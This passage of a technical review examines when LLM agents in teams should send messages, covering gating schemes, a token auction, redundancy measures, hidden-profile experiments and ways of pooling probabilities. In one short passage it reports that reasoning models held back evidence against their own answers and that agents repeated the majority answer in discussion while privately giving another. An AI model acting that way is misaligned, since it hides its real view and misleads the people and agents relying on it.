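An agent can also waste its partner's time by passing on something irrelevant. In *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two robots that explore a photorealistic house to answer questions such as "Where is the red bear cushion?" Each robot has three questions of its own and knows its partner's. Whenever a robot sees an object, a small language model, LLaMA3-8B, compares it with what the partner is looking for and picks one of four answers: it is the same object, is likely to be near the target, is not strongly related, or is too common to be informative. The robot reports the object only if the model picks one of the first two answers and gives that answer a high enough probability. If no object qualifies, the robot says nothing.

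The gate sets its thresholds using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers likely to contain the right one. The method needs a sample of cases with known answers. For the set to include the right answer 95% of the time, one normally sets the threshold so that 95% of the right answers in the sample score above it.

CommCP's thresholds are much stricter. According to the published description, an object passes as "the same" if its score is in the top 40% of the sample, and as "likely to be near" if it is in the top 18%. This keeps out weak claims but would also exclude most correct ones, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. The sample's "correct" answers were also just the options the model was most confident about, so calibrating on them can't reveal when the model is confidently wrong.

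The filter seems to help anyway. Robots that used it answered 68% of the questions correctly. Robots that explored by a fixed rule and didn't communicate took twice as long to reach 65%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the filter, the robots did about as well as a team that used similar exploration methods and never communicated. The robots in CommCP also sent each other finished answers, and removing that ability slowed them down, so the filter on objects doesn't account for the whole gain.

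Another control was meant to test whether it mattered which objects the robots reported, or only how many. Robots that reported randomly chosen objects did no better than robots that didn't communicate. This would be strong evidence for the gate if the random and gated versions reported the same number of objects, as Zhang and colleagues say when they introduce the control. When they discuss the result, however, they say that the control sent more information with less relevance. If so, the extra volume may have hurt the robots' performance.

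The gate tests whether a fact is relevant, but relevance alone doesn't make a message worth sending. For example, a robot may be certain it has found the cushion even though its partner found it a minute ago. The prompt has the model judge whether the trip would be worthwhile for the partner without giving it the distance.

### Trying to solve the problem alone first

In long tasks, agents constantly meet small obstacles, and many ask for help each time. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that makes an agent consider other remedies before asking for help. The agents construct buildings from a blueprint in Minecraft. Each agent has a private record of its inventory, task, position, current obstacle and recent actions, which changes only when the game confirms a result. A separate public record holds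 requests for materials, offers and refusals, and is normally closed.

The gate does nothing until a program detects an obstacle of a known type, such as a missing material. Simple rules settle the obvious cases. For the rest, the gate calculates a score from five features, each a whole number from 0 to 3:

- C is how critical the blocked step is to the building;
- R is how much easier it would be to get help than to work alone;
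- I is how far the delay would affect later work;
- L is how easily the agent could solve the problem itself;
- H is how often it has already asked without success.

Each feature has its own weight. The first three raise the score, and the last two lower it. The agent stays silent if the score is below a lower threshold and asks for help if it is above an upper one. If the score falls in between, a language model receives a short card with the feature values and chooses whether to ask.

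Suppose the score is 3C + 2R + 2I − 2L − H. An agent that lacks oak planks but can make them might have C = 1, R = 2, I = 0, L = 2 and H = 0, for a score of 3. If it lacks a part that it can't make and that the whole building depends on, it might have C = 3, R = 2, I = 3, L = 0 and H = 0, for a score of 19. A flat refusal raises H to 3 and lowers that score only to 16, which would hardly discourage the agent from asking again. A separate rule discourages repeated requests by imposing a waiting period and making the agent try something else.

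Jian and colleagues added the parts one at a time to MindCraft, a system whose agents discuss problems freely. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the tasks split materials between them to make cooperation harder. Success was measured by how accurately the finished building matched the blueprint.

| Version | Messages | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCraft | 78 | 184 | 21.5% |
| With separate private and public records | 66 | 172 | 23.3% |
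| With rules as well | 51 | 156 | 27.5% |
| With the score as well | 14 | 141 | 31.4% |
| With the language-model judge as well | 11 | 134 | 32.8% |

This is the most informative ablation of the four systems. The score, which is simple arithmetic, removed 37 messages and raised success by 3.9 points. The judge raised it by another 1.4 points. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with the much smaller Llama-3-8B gave a success rate of 31.6%, almost the same as having no judge. The gate also worked better with separate records. With the full gate but a single shared record, the team sent 42 messages and succeeded 27.1% of the time.

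The result is weaker evidence about silence than it seems, because an agent that doesn't ask for help hands its problem to a program that tries crafting, smelting and collecting materials in turn. A gate is more useful when agents have a good alternative to speaking, and the same gate might do harm in a team whose agents recover badly. The gate also calculates R using information that many agents would lack: the distribution of materials across the team, including whether a nearby teammate has the missing item to spare. Robot A would normally have to send a message to find that out.

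### An auction for the right to speak

The gates above assess one agent's message at a time. When several agents have messages to send and the team has a limited budget, the messages also compete for it. In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handle this competition with an auction system called DALA.

In each round, every agent first drafts a message. A small trained network marks the important words in the task to guide the draft. A second network predicts v, the total reward the team can expect if the agent broadcasts it. DALA then compares v with the average for all drafts in the round, divides by the standard deviation, and divides again by L, the length of the message in tokens. The bid is

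b = max(0, (v − average) / (standard deviation × L)).

The bid measures value per token, and a draft of average value or below bids zero.

This value per token also determines the form of the message. The agent sends its full text if the value is in the top third of the positive range, a summary if it is in the middle third, and only keywords if it is in the lowest third. The agent stays silent if the value is zero or below.

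An auctioneer then solves a knapsack problem, picking the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within the round's token limit. That limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of rounds left, up to a fixed maximum.

Finally, DALA gives each winner a penalty for reducing the other agents' chances of speaking. The penalty is the highest total that the other agents' bids could have reached without the winner, minus the total that the other winners' bids actually reached. During training, DALA subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the agent's reward, so that agents learn not to crowd out better messages. This is the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which economists use to give selfish bidders a reason to state their true values.

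### Why the auction can pick the wrong message

The auction's token limit already accounts for length, so dividing the bids by length counts it twice. Suppose the limit is 100 tokens and five agents have drafts with predicted values of 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so only the first two agents can bid above zero.

| Draft | Predicted value | Standardised value | Length | Bid |
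|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.015 |
| Second | 6 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

Together, the two drafts exceed the token limit. The auction picks the second without accounting for the 80 tokens left over, and rejects the first, which is more valuable and would have fitted on its own. The winner pays 0.015, the bid it displaced. If the auctioneer added up the standardised values without dividing by length, it would pick the first draft and still stay within the limit.

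With a limit of 120 tokens, both messages would win and neither agent would pay, because neither would displace the other. Payments therefore discourage long messages only when the budget is tight. They don't cover the tokens a message uses or the time others spend reading it.

Because the formula compares each draft with the round's average, agents with below-average drafts stay silent even when all five have useful facts and the budget has room for them. If no agent has anything useful to say, the above-average drafts still get bids above zero. The formula can rank messages within a round, but it can't identify rounds in which every agent should stay silent. Adding up the bids also treats messages as independent, so a fact counts twice when two agents report it.

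The formula doesn't match DALA's reported behaviour either. With a budget of a million tokens, agents were silent only 3.0% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the subject. But whenever drafts differ in value, at least one is below average, and the formula gives that agent a bid of zero. A silence rate of 3% would therefore require a team of more than thirty agents. The system that Fan and colleagues ran probably differs from the one they describe.

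### DALA's results

All the agents in DALA's experiments used a GPT-4 model from November 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the team scored 84.3%, compared with 82.1% for a single model with a plain prompt and 83.8% for one told to reason through complex steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the team scored 96.2%, compared with 85.4% for the single model with a plain prompt. The team used 6.2 million tokens there, while other methods based on discussion or repeated attempts used 14 to 26 million. For MMLU, Fan and colleagues give the team's token use as 380,000 in one place and 181,000 in another, compared with 150,000 for the single model.

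These benchmarks normally give the whole question to whoever answers it, which would leave the agents with no private information to share. Fan and colleagues say they divided essential facts, formulas or code among the agents so that none could solve a problem alone. They don't explain how they divided questions that a single model usually answers correctly, so readers can't tell whether the auction selected facts that other agents lacked or just arguments that they found persuasive.

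The ablations seem to support dividing by length. Without it, accuracy fell to 79.2% on MMLU and 89.8% on GSM8K, and average token use rose from 3.2 to 4.9 million. The division may teach agents to write briefly, which could outweigh the occasional wrong choice. However, every version with a part removed scored below the single model on MMLU, including one that only replaced the changing per-round budget with a fixed one. This is odd, because a slightly worse auction should not make a team less accurate than a single model. The remaining parts may have needed adjusting after each removal.

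Fan and colleagues also report that agents learned "strategic silence". When they cut the budget from a million tokens to 100,000, silence rose to between 33% and 40%, and the share of full-text messages in science and technology subjects fell from 30.6% to 2.1%. But a smaller budget forces agents to say less whether or not they choose well when to speak. The network that predicts value provides better evidence. Another model, OpenAI's o3, sorted the content of messages into critical and non-critical information, and during training the network came to assign higher values to the critical information.

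A designer can avoid estimating the value of messages by limiting which agents may message each other. AgentPrune-R, which Fan and colleagues compared with DALA, removes links between agents in a random pattern. It scored 83.9% on MMLU and 95.8% on GSM8K, within half a point of DALA on both, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens on MMLU (taking the higher count for DALA) and 1.2 times as many on GSM8K. An agent also has no reason to draft a message to a teammate it has no link to, whereas agents in DALA write a draft before they learn whether they may speak. But a limit on links can't respond to events. If A has no link to B, A can never tell B about the medicine box, and if there is a link, A still has to decide when to use it.

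### Comparing a message with its absence

Agents that can stay silent don't necessarily do so. In the MUTE experiments, which tested trained agents that do not use language, agents with a silent option still communicated close to 100% of the time. Penalties for sending messages made the agents quieter but too often suppressed the wrong messages. A uniform penalty discourages every message equally, so an agent has to work out from the team's overall result which messages it should still send.

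MUTE instead judges a message counterfactually, by comparing what happens with it and without it. For the robots, this would mean running the search twice from the moment A could speak, once with the message and once without. If B finds the box 8 steps sooner with the message, and sending it takes 2 steps, the message was worth sending. The gate can then learn from many such comparisons when to send a message.

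The comparison is harder with language models because two runs can differ even when nothing has changed. Suppose a message saves 3 steps on average, and episode length has a standard deviation of 10 steps. Distinguishing the saving from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 90 runs with the message and 90 without. PCE uses 44,000 tokens per episode of C-WAH, so evaluating one message would take about 8 million tokens, or somewhat less if each run starts partway through. Trained agents with small networks need far less compute to repeat an episode.

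A test that uses less compute is to give the receiver's model the same prompt with and without the message and see whether its next action changes. This takes only a few model calls and would identify many redundant messages. But a changed action isn't necessarily a better one, and a message can matter several steps later, as when A tells B where a key is before B has found the locked cupboard.

The full comparison would still be practical for building a gate, though not for running one. C-WAH and TDW-MAT are simulations, so researchers could replay a few hundred decisions and record the kinds of situation in which a message helped. CommCP could calibrate its thresholds on those results instead of on its model's own confidence, and PCE could check its estimates of gain against the same results. Outside a simulator, a team can't replay a decision, so a gate built this way would depend on its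 training situations resembling the real ones.

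## How much is left to say when agents see the same things?

A gate with no information about what the receiver knows will pass relevant messages that contain nothing new. The risk grows as the agents' observations overlap more. Two robots in one kitchen see mostly the same objects, and four agents with the same briefing have read mostly the same facts. The receiver already knows, or could see, much of what another agent could tell it.

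### Measuring what a message adds

Let Y be the right decision, K everything the receiver knows, and M the message. The information that M adds about Y is

I(Y; M | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, M),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled choice has none. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* uses the same quantity, called conditional mutual information, to measure what a team loses when its agents send summaries of their evidence.

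If B thinks the medicine box is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom, A's message about its location adds 1 bit. If B has already seen the box, the message adds nothing. A message about the hall lamp also adds nothing, because the lamp doesn't affect where B should look. A message that adds zero bits is therefore either redundant or irrelevant, and in both cases A should not send it.

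A positive result doesn't show that the message is worth sending. Suppose B is 90% sure that the box is in the kitchen, and an unreliable report lowers this to 80%. B has learned something about the right decision but still goes to the kitchen, so the report saves no steps.

Agents can send redundant messages even when they have seen entirely different things. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for a puzzle in which two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns naming the better of two actions. The answer depends on a chain of random bits. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob sees the even-numbered ones. Alice starts by naming the action that the first bit favours. Bob's bit can weaken the case for that action but never overturn it, so Bob names the same action whatever he sees, and so does every later speaker. No message after the first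 adds any information. In an example with three bits, the agents end up with the wrong action a quarter of the time, judged by all three bits together.

Language-model agents lack the probabilities for this calculation, so Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a rougher score in a system that steers group discussions. The score combines a message's word overlap with earlier messages and a language model's judgement of whether the message repeats them. Another score rates whether the message adds a new fact that supports or eliminates an answer. Both scores compare the message only with the discussion so far, so if both robots have seen the box but neither has mentioned it, A's message about it would count as new.

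### Estimating what the partner has seen

Let q be the probability that B has already seen the box. If B has seen it, A's message saves nothing. If B hasn't, suppose it would try the wrong room half the time and lose 10 steps. On average, the message saves

10 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 5(1 − q) steps.

Sending it takes 2 steps, so it is worthwhile only when q is below 0.6. On average, the team gains half a step if q is 0.5 and loses 1.5 steps if q is 0.9.

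A therefore needs to estimate what B knows. Asking B is a poor way to find out, because the question and answer would take 4 steps, while telling B takes 2. But A can often estimate q from where B has been. q is high if B has searched the kitchen since someone put the box there, and near zero if B has spent the whole time upstairs.

B's movements are also evidence of what B has seen. Even if A starts with q at 0.7, which is too high to justify a message, it should send one when it sees B turn towards the bedroom, because that turn means B can't have seen the box. Agents that update their beliefs about a partner only from dialogue, as CoBel-World's do, miss this evidence.

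### When repetition helps

Some repetition is worth the tokens it uses. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a sensor gives the right answer 70% of the time. After one reading of "faulty", the probability of a fault is 0.7. If a second agent with its own sensor also reads "faulty", the probability rises to

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

Before anyone sees the results, the first reading is expected to provide 0.12 bits of information, and the second another 0.10. But if the second agent is only repeating what the first one said, its message adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.7. The two messages could have the same wording in either case, so a receiver that doesn't know where they came from may count one observation twice and become too confident. The same problem arises when agents report probabilities based partly on shared evidence, and it has a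 standard correction.

Language models make this mistake. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave models notes from a group discussion and asked them to choose among three options. Each note began with tags naming the agents who had stated it. The researchers had assigned the facts to the agents, so a fact with four tags was no better supported than a fact with one. When every agent held the misleading facts and only one agent held each helpful fact, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. Removing the tags improved two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 14.4 and 13.3 percentage points. Shuffling the tags at random helped these two models almost as much, so the information in the tags had misled them.

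When every agent held the helpful facts, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. Four tags should carry extra weight if four agents checked something independently. An agent that confirms an earlier message should therefore say how it knows, such as "I also saw it" or "B told me".

Repeating a message can also help when the first copy is lost. Suppose B is certain to go the wrong way without help, and a fraction ℓ of messages get lost. The second copy helps only if the first is lost and the second arrives, so it saves 10ℓ(1 − ℓ) steps on average. If a quarter of messages get lost, the repeat saves 1.9 steps, slightly less than the 2 it takes to send. If a third get lost, it saves 2.2 steps and is worth sending. Above a loss rate of about 72%, it is no longer worth sending, because the second copy would probably get lost too. A can do better by watching whether B turns round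 before deciding whether to repeat the message.

### An experiment on sharing observations

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents gain from knowing what their partner has seen, using agents that exchange no written messages. The 1,000 household tasks come from PARTNR, a benchmark in which a robot and a simulated human tidy a house together. The same language model controls both. They know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and each normally knows only what it has seen itself.

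The researchers turned three kinds of help on and off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- With partner observation, an agent in the same room as its partner can see what the partner is doing, such as picking up an apple, and what objects are in the partner's view.
- With object exchange, a program merges everything the two agents know about the positions and states of objects whenever they are in the same room.
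- With prediction, the model has to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

They ran every combination once with each of four models. Without prediction, the average number of simulator steps and the share of tasks completed were:

| Model | Neither | Partner observation | Object exchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,214 (60.9%) | 4,022 (58.8%) | 4,914 (54.3%) | 3,781 (62.3%) |
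| Llama-3.1-70B, compressed | 3,056 (76.0%) | 3,425 (76.2%) | 3,041 (76.9%) | 3,095 (77.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4,118 (80.4%) | 3,193 (81.2%) | 3,081 (79.9%) | 2,911 (81.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,857 (82.3%) | 3,112 (83.6%) | 2,951 (82.2%) | 2,794 (82.4%) |

Object exchange cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in success. Partner observation saved these two models almost as many steps, and it reduced unnecessary rearrangements for every model, from 44.3% of actions to 33.0% for Gemini. Its gains in success, at most 1.3 points, are small enough to be chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that object exchange mainly makes agents faster, while partner observation mainly improves the quality of their work, but the similar savings in steps make the two effects less distinct than that conclusion suggests.

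For these two models, object exchange and partner observation were largely redundant. Object exchange saved Gemini 1,037 steps on its own, but only 282 when the agents could already observe each other. For DeepSeek, the saving fell from 906 steps to 318. Some of this overlap comes from the design, because partner observation also shows an agent the objects that its partner can currently see. The results still illustrate that the value of a message depends on what other information the receiver has. Measuring each channel separately and adding the savings would greatly overestimate the benefit of having both.

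The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with object exchange alone. Its task completion fell by 6.6 points, it took 17% more steps, and 69.6% of its actions were unnecessary rearrangements. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest this happened because the program merges the records without marking which agent supplied what, so an object that the partner is already dealing with can look like a new job. They didn't test this explanation directly, but adding partner observation removed the problem. If they are right, a robot that reports a cup on the table should also say that it is about to move the cup.

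The exchange channel also took no time, used no messages, and copied the true state of each object from the simulator. The 25% is therefore the benefit before subtracting any communication overhead. Gemini's agents spent roughly 365 simulator steps on each action they chose, so the saving is about three actions per agent. If each exchange had taken as long as an average action, three exchanges would have cancelled the benefit. However, the channel worked only when the agents were in the same room. A message can also reach a partner at the other end of the house, who is least likely to have seen the same things.

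Asking the agents to predict each other lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. The agents mentioned their partners far more often in their reasoning, but even the most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action only about 35% of the time. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to do a job may not do it itself.

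This doesn't show that predicting a partner is always harmful. The prediction and the agent's own plan had to fit into the same 250 tokens, so prediction may have left too little room for planning. CoBel-World's agents also predict their partners' plans, but in separate prompts. For DeepSeek, the loss shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 when the agents had both other kinds of help, which suggests that predictions do less damage when an agent has something to base them on.

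The researchers also gave the two Llama models complete, current knowledge of every object in the house. Tasks took 43% fewer steps than without either kind of help, but the rate of unnecessary rearrangement fell by only 6% for the small model and 14% for the large one. Two agents that see the same things can still get in each other's way, because neither knows what the other is about to do.

### Hidden profiles

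In the robot examples, the main danger is sending a message that the partner doesn't need. Groups discussing a decision often send such messages too, by repeating what everyone knows, but they also leave out what only one member knows. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Every member receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these reveal the right option only when the group puts them together.

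*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports an analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups of people discussed far more shared than unique information. They also solved hidden profiles (problems that require pooling unique information) much less often than groups whose members had all the facts. Part of the imbalance arises because more people can mention a shared fact. If each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact they all know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a fact only one of them knows comes up with probability 0.3. With seven members, the shared fact's probability rises to 0.92, while the unique fact's stays at 0.3.

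Reducing repetition doesn't necessarily bring out private facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups chose among candidates with or without a language model as facilitator. Groups with individual-level facilitation repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator, but they revealed only slightly more private facts about the best candidate, 1.9 on average compared with 1.7. Groups with group-level facilitation revealed 2.3.

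*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should take the driveway to North Hill. But each fact looks minor by itself, so an agent that considered only its own might reasonably decide not to mention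 it.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups of four people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, even though it did better than people when it had all the facts.

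The agents mostly failed to share the facts, but they could reason well enough once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when a program made each agent state everything it knew at the start. Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On the three tasks, accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20.

Some of the failure may come from the instructions. The prompt instructed agents to keep each turn to one or two sentences and did not indicate that their facts differed. Telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised their accuracy on the three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A designer who knows which agent received which documents can easily give more guidance.

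Stating everything works well when agents have few facts to state. Imel and colleagues count about four shared facts in a HiddenBench task, plus one private fact per agent. Four agents that state everything therefore make about 20 statements, 16 of them redundant. If they knew which facts they shared, they would need only four statements. With a shared briefing of 1,000 facts, stating everything would take 4,004 statements to convey the same four new facts.

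The problem persists in newer models. When Imel and colleagues ran HiddenBench discussions using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning mode off, agents stated a private fact in full only 1.7% of the time, although this count misses paraphrases. A model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes.

Reasoning before answering may even make agents less forthcoming. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks they had designed. Reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. The older GPT-4o mini more often shared enough facts to settle the question, but was worse at using them. Agents also sometimes repeated the majority's answer in discussion but gave a different one when queried separately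 in private. Such a message is redundant, and it hides a disagreement that could have led the others to reconsider.

Agents share more when asked for the right things. Li and colleagues tried a short protocol in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarises the evidence and votes. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The system by Babu and colleagues instead chooses after every message whom to ask and what to ask for. Over 12 models, its best version averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. The most important request was for the most informative facts from agents that had said little. But before each turn, the system tries out every kind of request and has all the agents update their beliefs after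 each trial, so its discussions take many more model calls than their short length suggests.

HiddenBench probably exaggerates the benefit of favouring unique facts, because its shared facts always point to the wrong answer. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision problems and varied which facts were shared. They gave a model a limited set of notes, starting with the facts that the fewest agents had stated. The model was 90% to 97% accurate when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but 18% to 40% accurate in the reverse arrangement. Averaged over all the arrangements, choosing the rarest facts worked no better than choosing at random.

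## What must a message contain for the team to decide well?

Whether the decision depends on a fact is a better guide to what to send than the fact's rarity. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Yi-Yun Chu and Xiaobin Shen separate three requirements for deciding well. Sufficiency means the message preserves everything in the sender's evidence that matters to the joint decision. Selection means the sender picks out the evidence that matters. Use, which they call utilization, means the receiver draws the right conclusion from the message.

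In the search for the medicine box, it isn't enough for A to tell B "I'm 90% sure we'll find it", because B can't tell from that where to go. If A describes the hall lamp and leaves out the box, A has selected the wrong information. If A reports that the box is in the kitchen and B still walks to the bedroom, B has failed to use the message.

Chu and Shen tested the requirements on small artificial tasks whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They mainly used compressed versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. They measured communication in delivered tokens, so a message to two receivers counts twice.

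### Probabilities in place of evidence

An agent can condense any amount of evidence into one number, its probability that the answer is yes. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the team must decide whether the delivery matches the order. Whichever type an agent sees, it still puts the chance of a match at 50%. Both agents honestly report this, and neither learns anything, however often they repeat the exchange. If either agent named the type it knows, the other would know the answer.

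Chu and Shen measure what a team loses by exchanging probabilities as

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where Y is the right answer, S is what all the agents know, U is all their private evidence, and P is the set of probabilities they would report if they calculated perfectly. H is uncertainty in bits, as before. For the connectors, the uncertainty is 1 bit given the probabilities and zero given the evidence, so Δ is 1 bit, which is the whole question. A better model can't reduce this loss, because the formula already assumes perfect calculation.

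With independent sensors, the loss is zero. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents have all read an inspection report with the verdict "faulty", and such reports are right 75% of the time. Each agent has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors read "sound". The inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fault, and a sensor reading of "sound" multiplies them by 3/7. Each agent therefore has odds of 9 to 7 and reports a 56% chance of a fault.

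Averaging the reports gives 56%. Multiplying the three odds gives 68%, which is worse, because it counts the inspection three times. Corrected pooling divides out the extra copies:

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_Sⁿ⁻¹,

where O₁ to Oₙ are the agents' odds and O_S is the odds from the shared information alone. Here the result is (9/7)³ / 3² ≈ 0.24, or a 19% chance of a fault. The machine is probably sound, even though every agent leaned the other way.

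The correction works when the private readings are independent given the machine's true state. Both Qwen models reported probabilities accurate enough for the correction to recover the exact answer in all 32 patterns of readings that Chu and Shen tried. But sending the probabilities took 33.6 delivered tokens and four model calls, one of them to estimate O_S, while sending the three raw readings took 24 tokens and one call.

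A more detailed version of the connector task shows how much accuracy a team can lose by sharing probabilities instead of specifications. One agent knew the connector, capacity and temperature rating that an order required, and the other knew the product's. Corrected pooling gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a reader that received the specifications was right in all 60. The pooled result was the same for both Qwen models and for Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the message format.

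Even corrected pooling's score of 44 out of 60 (73%) overstates how useful the probabilities are, because an agent that always answered "no" would be right 72% of the time without any messages. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, since half have matching connectors, three quarters of those have enough capacity, and three quarters of the remainder suit the temperature.

In another test, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor and half of a code that was informative only when complete. They made nine versions, in which the calculated loss from exchanging probabilities ranged from 0 to 1 bit. For Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss in all nine. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two often differed because the model miscalculated its own probabilities and misread the full evidence.

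Economists call clues complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other, like the two connectors, and substitutes if each is worth less, like several sensors on one machine. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that if two ideal reasoners hold substitutes and their estimates come to agree, those estimates are close to what they would believe after sharing everything. With complements, they can agree immediately and be wrong. In the village evacuation problem, the high river and the dam release are complements, since neither fact alone rules out the bridge. A designer who suspects complements should have agents send the evidence itself. PACT, the format in *What Should Agents Say?*, has a separate field for it.

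### Exchanging intended actions

An agent can send even less by naming only the action it would take. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves that two agents who take turns naming their preferred action soon agree, meaning that each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own on a scale from 0 to 1. In all but a fraction δ of cases, they agree within 1/(εδ) messages, which is 100 if ε and δ are both 0.1. Their final choices are also better on average than their initial ones.

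The proof requires the agents' forecasts to be right on average across the cases where they name a given action in reply to another given action. The agents can learn to make such forecasts over a long series of cases if they find out the true outcome after each one. The proof guarantees agreement and improvement, but the agents may still miss the best decision that their combined evidence supports.

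*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which exchanging predictions also pools the agents' evidence. Whenever a model with both agents' evidence could beat a constant guess, some model with only one agent's evidence must also be able to beat it, if only slightly. Under this condition, the agents can match the best model in a chosen class that uses all the evidence. A version of the result covers agents that exchange only their preferred actions. The connectors violate the condition, because knowing either type alone doesn't improve on a guess. These methods are most useful when agents can't share the evidence itself, for example because the law forbids it or one agent can't read the other's medical images.

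Shi and colleagues argue against messages that contain only an intended action. Two agents can prefer the same action for different reasons and with different confidence, and the action's name hides both. They propose that agents send a probability for each possible action. Probabilities solve their puzzle about Alice and Bob, in which agents that name actions only repeat the first choice. With three hidden bits, each +1 or −1, the probability that action 1 is right is

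p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Alice knows only that the first term favours action 1, so she reports 0.70. Bob works out from this that b₁ is +1, combines it with his own bit, and reports 0.55. Alice infers Bob's bit from the drop, includes b₃, and reports 0.45, so the team correctly chooses action 2.

The numbers work as a code because each one identifies the bits that produced it. If the weight on b₁ were zero, Alice and Bob would both report 0.50 whatever they saw, which would put them in the same position as with the connectors. If the weight were 0.001, Alice would report 0.501 or 0.499, and both would round to 0.50 at the nearest percent.

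The numbers must also be calibrated, meaning that when an agent reports 0.7, the action is right 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues' method also requires this to hold within each group when the cases are sorted by the partner's latest report. An agent whose answers drift towards its partner's does not meet this requirement.

They tested the idea on six-by-six mazes in which each of two agents saw half the cells. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before each joint move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. With small networks trained on the task, exchanging probabilities worked better than exchanging actions. With GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, probabilities that the models stated in text worked no better than actions, and sometimes worse. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with probabilities.

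Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled each model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities. This gain may not reflect better communication, because every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the network for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

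Agents that sent their full responses solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. Each agent's half of the map fits in a grid of 36 characters, but none of the formats required the agent to copy it out. Requiring this would have been the natural way to test whether sending evidence works better than sending probabilities, and for a map this small, sending evidence might well have worked better.

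### Asking before telling

An agent that sends evidence must choose which evidence to send. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of K error codes, and another knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual must speak first, it doesn't know which entry matters.

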